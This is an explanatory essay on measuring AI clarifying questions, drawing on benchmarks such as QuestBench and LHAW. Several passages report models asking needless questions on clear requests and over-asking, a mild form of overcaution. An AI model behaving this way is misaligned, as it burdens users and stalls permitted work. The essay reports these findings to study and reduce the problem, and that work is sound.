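A model can ask a clear question at a sensible moment and still waste the user's time. Suppose somebody requests a login system without mentioning where sessions should go, and the model asks how long the tokens should be. The request was incomplete, and token length was one of the missing details, but the code would have served this user just as well without the question. A developer needs four separate measurements to notice this, because each one overlooks something:

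| Measurement | How to compute it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a reference list | Compare what the model raised with a list of known gaps | Gaps nobody listed, and whether the listed ones mattered |
| Asking at the right time | Compare how often the model asks on ambiguous and on clear requests | Whether it asked about the right thing |
| Improvement of the final result | Subtract the score without the question from the score with it | What the question demanded of the user |
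| Burden on the user | Count questions, words and minutes, and ask users how it felt | What the user got in return |

### Problems with a right question

A reference list is most useful when it is certain to be correct. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) achieves this with logic, planning and primary-school maths problems that each lack one necessary value. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many are left. If $x_0$ is the number she had and $x_1$ the number she ate, the answer is $y = x_0 - x_1$. The problem already gives $x_1 = 1$, so the model only needs to ask for $x_0$. It picks its question from a list of options, so a program can mark the choice without a judge.

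The table shows how often four models picked a right question, in percent:

| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths, as equations | Maths, in words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |

The maths problems average three or four variables, compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning, so there are far fewer wrong questions a model could ask.

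Li, Kim and Wang also checked whether the models failed because the problems were too hard. Gemini solved at least one completed version of every logic problem but picked a right question for only 37% of them. This check was lenient because the answer to a logic problem is either true or false, so a model can guess it. In planning, where guessing is much harder, Gemini picked a right question for 54% of the problems it could solve and 47% of all problems. Being able to solve a problem therefore helps a model find the missing value but doesn't guarantee that it will.

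These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do much better. Later studies have mostly changed the test instead of repeating it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) asked models how many values, from zero to four, were missing from a logic problem. They mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one only 0.6% of the time, but when two or more values were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time.

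A list of possible questions also hints that something is missing. In *MIRA-Math* (2026), models have to write their own request for the missing value, and a second language model that holds the value accepts the request only if it is precise enough. Zhao and colleagues turned QuestBench's maths problems into open conversations, in which a model could also answer straight away. Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained the missing value before answering only 34% of the time. Training on the rubric reward raised that rate from 38% to 84% for their own small model, and raised its share of right answers from 32% to 54%. QuestBench's original scores aren't comparable with these, but the gap suggests choosing a question from a list is much easier than deciding to ask one.

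Most requests have no such answer key. When Zhao and colleagues audited 50 of their own incomplete requests, the list of missing details was complete or had only minor gaps for 45 of them. For the other five, a model could lose marks for asking a useful question that wasn't on the list. AssumptionMiner's F1 scores are even less certain, because GPT-4o wrote the reference and people checked only a small part of it. A developer can improve a list by showing users the model's questions that aren't on it and adding the ones they find useful.

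### How selectivity can mislead

CIGAsk, the system that Li and colleagues trained with a bonus for well-timed questions, asked about 87.3% of the ambiguous financial requests and 26.0% of the clear ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two rates, is 0.613. That sounds good, but only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. For 1,000 requests with the same mix, the numbers are:

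| | Ambiguous | Clear | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model asks | 140 | 218 | 358 |
| Model answers directly | 20 | 622 | 642 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The model asks about 140 of the ambiguous requests and 218 of the clear ones, so only 39% of its questions are about ambiguous requests. If every question takes a minute, those questions must save an average of more than $358/140 \approx 2.6$ minutes each for users to save time overall.

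In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is ambiguous, and the model asks about a fraction $r$ of the ambiguous requests and $f$ of the clear ones, then

$$\text{share of questions on ambiguous requests} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Selectivity, $r - f$, doesn't depend on $\pi$, but the share of questions that fall on ambiguous requests depends on it heavily. If 79% of the requests in a dataset were ambiguous, CIGAsk's two rates would give a share of 93%. When ambiguity is rare, the rate on clear requests matters most. With the original mix, cutting CIGAsk's rate on clear requests from 26% to 3% would raise the share from 39% to about 85%, even if its rate on ambiguous requests didn't rise.

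With a prompt that let it choose at each turn between asking and answering, untrained Qwen2.5-7B did worse than chance at choosing which requests to ask about. It asked questions about 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones. Only 13% of its questions would concern ambiguous requests, compared with 16% if it had picked requests at random.

These figures don't measure the quality of the questions. Removing the information-gain reward, for example, worsened the answers CIGAsk gave after asking a question but left its selectivity almost unchanged, at 0.596. The figures also depend on who decided which requests were ambiguous. Li and colleagues warn that their bonus inherits the annotators' judgements, so a model may treat people unevenly depending on how they phrase things.

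A test's rules can distort timing scores too. Zhao and colleagues ran a strict version of their benchmark in which the first reply had to be a question and the second an answer. On requests containing false claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in its first reply in 387 of 400 cases and scored 1%. Under the ordinary rules, it had been right 84% of the time. A model that knows a claim is false can often correct it without asking anything, so the 1% mostly reflects the rule about the first reply.

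### Producing the result both ways

A more direct way to find out whether an assumption mattered is to produce the result with the assumption and with its alternative:

1. Write two complete requests that differ only in the detail in question, such as sessions in memory or in a database.
2. Generate several results from each request, because a model's replies vary.
3. Have the user score the results without knowing which request each came from. If this isn't practical, use a judge whose scores agree with users' scores on a sample.
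4. Compare results from the same request with each other as well. The detail has to make a bigger difference than this random variation.

Suppose ten people score the two versions of the login system out of 100. The scores are invented:

| People | Sessions in memory | Sessions in a database |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three who need sessions to survive a restart | 40 | 90 |
| Seven who want a quick demonstration | 85 | 75 |
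| Average | 71.5 | 79.5 |

If the model uses memory by default, asking about storage improves the result by 50 points for three of the ten people, which raises the average by 15 points to 86.5. But making the database the default would raise the average by 8 points without asking. Asking would then add only 7 more, by giving the other seven people the version they prefer. The value of information is therefore 7 points, and the other 8 come from replacing a poor default. A developer who compares asking only with the current default may train a model to ask questions that a better default would make less useful.

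The averages also hide how much the detail matters to some people. The two versions differ by 8 points on average but by 50 for those who need sessions to survive a restart. Recording the difference for each person is therefore better than giving each assumption a single importance weight.

For a stated assumption, the developer also has to know how often users notice when it is wrong, which is the fraction $r$ in the cost rule from the last section. The developer can estimate $r$ by planting some wrong assumptions among the right ones in a test with consenting users and counting how many of the wrong ones they correct. If users correct 5 of 50, stating assumptions in that form does little good, however accurate the statements are.

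### Computing the value exactly

In some planning problems, a program can compute how much a missing fact matters. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 such tasks, including scheduling drivers and assigning nurses. An AI agent gets a short request and incomplete records, while an operator (a person or simulated user) knows several facts that the records lack. The agent can question the operator before it submits a plan.

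The loss $\ell$ of a plan is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best possible one, up to 1. Let $\theta$ be the problem without a certain fact $h$, and $\theta_h$ the same problem with it. An agent that hasn't asked about $h$ has to choose one plan $x$ without knowing which problem it faces. The regret is the loss it still risks if it chooses the safest plan:

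$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\theta),\ \ell(x;\theta_h)\}.$$

If one plan is best either way, the regret is zero and the question has no value.

One task involves driving passengers door to door with two vehicles. According to the records, the first vehicle must return by 11:40, but today it must return by 10:00. The regret for this fact is 0.353 when the agent knows only the records and 0.007 when it knows everything else. For a limit of 25 minutes per ride, the regret rises from zero to 0.141 once the agent knows the other facts. A test that changes one assumption at a time can therefore mislead, so a developer should run it both with and without the other details.

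Another task shows why a worse outcome doesn't prove that a question would have helped. A sweet manufacturer can make at most $2,800 today. If glucose syrup were still at its recorded price, the manufacturer could make $3,250. But the same blend of ingredients is best at either price, so asking about the price couldn't have saved any money.

To check whether agents ask about what matters, Tang and colleagues paired each fact that changes the best plan with a "twin" that sounds equally important but doesn't change it. In one example, the fact that matters is the first vehicle's earlier return, and its twin is that the second vehicle must be back by 10:40. Four frontier models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. A score that counted every recovered fact would not have shown that the models were only slightly better at finding the important ones.

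Regret doesn't take probability into account. A fact that would ruin a plan has high regret even if it is true on one day in a thousand, so a developer deciding whether a question is worth asking every day also needs to know how often the fact is true.

### Controls for guessing, extra turns and longer questions

A better final result doesn't prove that the questions helped, because the model may have become better at guessing. Testing the model when it can't ask questions checks for this. In the image study, training hardly changed how many hidden details the assistants recovered when they couldn't ask.

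It also helps to include a condition in which the model gets every detail at the start. If $S_0$ is the score without questions, $S_q$ the score with them and $S_1$ the score with full information, the questions closed this share of the gap:

$$\frac{S_q - S_0}{S_1 - S_0}.$$

If $S_1$ is also low, missing information wasn't the main problem. Missing information was the main problem in the planning tasks. When the four models got all the facts, 5–28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58–98% when they had to ask. The best model's average loss rose from 0.03 to 0.60.

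Tang and colleagues score the first plan separately, because the agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent and people as operators, 32.9% of first plans were impossible to carry out, but after up to two revisions only 7.6% were. A developer who looked only at the final plans could conclude that the agent had asked good questions, when it had instead fixed its plans after operators rejected them.

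One assistant may also do better than another because it asks more questions, or because each question covers more. Giving both the same number of questions rules out the first explanation but also removes any credit for stopping at the right time, so it is best to report results with and without a fixed number.

Length is harder to control. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, people who answered the same number of questions still read and wrote about 190 more words with the trained assistant. In *LHAW*, a language model checked AI agents' questions for faults, and the most common fault it found was packing several questions into one. A developer could count each part of such a question separately, or set the same word limit for both assistants.

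A conversation also gives the model extra turns to think. To measure their effect, a developer can have the simulated user answer "no preference" to every question. Any improvement that remains came from something other than the user's answers.

### Getting the answer and keeping the guess

A good question can also fail to improve the result because the model doesn't fully act on the answer. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that engineers will use the memo to discuss why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads as if it were meant to impress a board. The paper calls such traces of the first interpretation "contamination".

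They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 290 generated writing, planning and coding tasks, plus some written by hand. Each model got the same information in three ways: all at once, with the clarification first, or with the ambiguous request first. Success and the share of explicit constraints that the results met were as follows, in percent:

| Model | Order of information | Success | Constraints met |
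|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All at once | 54.2 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Clarification first | 50.0 | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ambiguous request first | 42.8 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | All at once | 62.3 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Clarification first | 55.4 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ambiguous request first | 45.7 | 71.8 |

Both models did worst when the ambiguous request came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro still met about the same share of constraints, so a checklist of explicit requirements would have missed the problem.

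When the ambiguous request came first, coding had the lowest success rate, at 24%, compared with 69% for writing. It also had about twice as much contamination. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption becomes part of a program's structure, where a small edit can't remove it. But the coding tasks may also have been harder to begin with.

A model's acknowledgement of a correction did not reliably indicate whether the correction had changed the result. In coding, the models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections but acted on 86.4%. In writing, they acknowledged 84.0% but acted on 94.3%.

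In a small follow-up, telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% and removed all measured contamination. These percentages are consistent with 40 tasks per condition, which would make the difference four tasks. In another small test, models that listed their assumptions and answered without asking still committed to a wrong interpretation 27% of the time, compared with 40% for those that answered directly. Asking for clarification first prevented this, but some contamination remained unless the model also wrote a new answer from the clarified request.

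The evidence is limited to two models from 2025, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged the results, including its own. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the order effect may partly reflect a tendency to give the latest message more weight. They also acknowledge that their follow-up tests don't show that a prompt solves the problem in general.

Scoring questions by the final result can underrate a good question if the model misuses the answer. Suppose a model asks where to store sessions and the user answers "database", but half the revised code still stores them in memory. The question would get a low score because of the model's mistake. A developer can check for this by giving the clarified request to a fresh copy of the model. If the fresh result is much better than the revised one, the question was good and the model needs training in how to use answers.

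### How much asking people tolerate

Counting questions only roughly measures the burden on the user. In the image study, people answered fewer questions with the trained assistant but read and wrote more words. The paper notes that none of its measures shows whether the work felt easier.

That study does give some idea of people's patience. Although participants could answer up to 15 questions, half of the sessions ended after three answers or fewer, and at least a quarter after one or none. A $2 bonus for good results may have kept participants going longer than usual, but people working on their own projects may have more reason to continue, so these figures may not apply elsewhere.

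A model can also ask too few questions. In runs where the model asked at least one question, the judge in *LHAW* found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% and Gemini models asked too little in 31%. Across all models, the judge found too little asking in 26% of these runs and in 48% of the ones that failed. More questions might have rescued some of the failed runs, though harder tasks could also have caused both the failures and the shortage of questions.

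People don't always give useful answers, which adds to the burden when the model has to ask again. Tang and colleagues collected 79 sessions with 19 human operators. After a wrong plan, 43% of the operators' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with only 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator. Tests with simulated users therefore tend to underestimate how many turns a correction takes. Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to build a simulated operator that replies more like a person.

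The burden and the benefit come in different units, so they are hard to combine in a single score. One solution is to let people try both assistants on their own tasks and then choose one for the next task. Their choice reflects both the better result and the annoyance of getting it, but not mistakes they haven't noticed.

### Judges that make mistakes

Most of these measurements rely on a language model as a judge. Suppose the judge passes a fraction $s$ of the good results and wrongly passes a fraction $e$ of the bad ones. Then

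$$\text{measured improvement} = (s - e) \times \text{true improvement}.$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, a true improvement of 20 points would be measured as 16. This makes a method look less effective than it is, but it doesn't make a method appear to help when it doesn't.

A judge that treats two assistants differently can give one a higher pass rate even when they are equally good. Suppose half of each assistant's results are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good results from both. One assistant writes longer results, and the judge passes 20% of its bad ones, compared with 10% of the other's. The pass rates are then 55% and 50%.

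Comparing several judges can reveal errors specific to one judge, but it can miss errors they share, such as a preference for long and confident replies. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, different judges nearly always agreed on whether a final answer was right but often disagreed on which missing details a question had covered. Only the final answers had a known solution to compare against. Another judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, also ranked their trained model above the untrained one, which makes it less likely that the result came from a quirk of the original judge.

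A better check is to have users score a few hundred of their own results, then use those scores to estimate $s$ and $e$ separately for each assistant. Outside raters are less suitable because they don't know which details the user cared about.

### Mistakes that never happen

Even with perfect judges, the benefit of a question is hard to see in the records of a live service. If the model asks about storage and the user chooses a database, nobody gets logged out by a restart, so the record shows the interruption but not the problem it prevented. Shao and colleagues, for example, counted clarification loops as friction in the conversations they analysed.

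A developer can estimate how many mistakes the questions prevent by withholding a small random share of them and comparing how often mistakes occur with and without them. This is acceptable only where a mistake is easy to reverse, and it takes a lot of data. If questions reduce serious mistakes from 2% of conversations to 1%, each group needs about 2,300 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

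For code, a developer can test whether a question helped without withholding questions from any users. Each time a user answers a question, the system can also write a hidden version of the program without using the answer. Once the user has accepted the real program, the developer can run both through the same tests. If the hidden program logs everyone out after a restart and the accepted one doesn't, the question prevented that mistake, unless the user would have caught it anyway.
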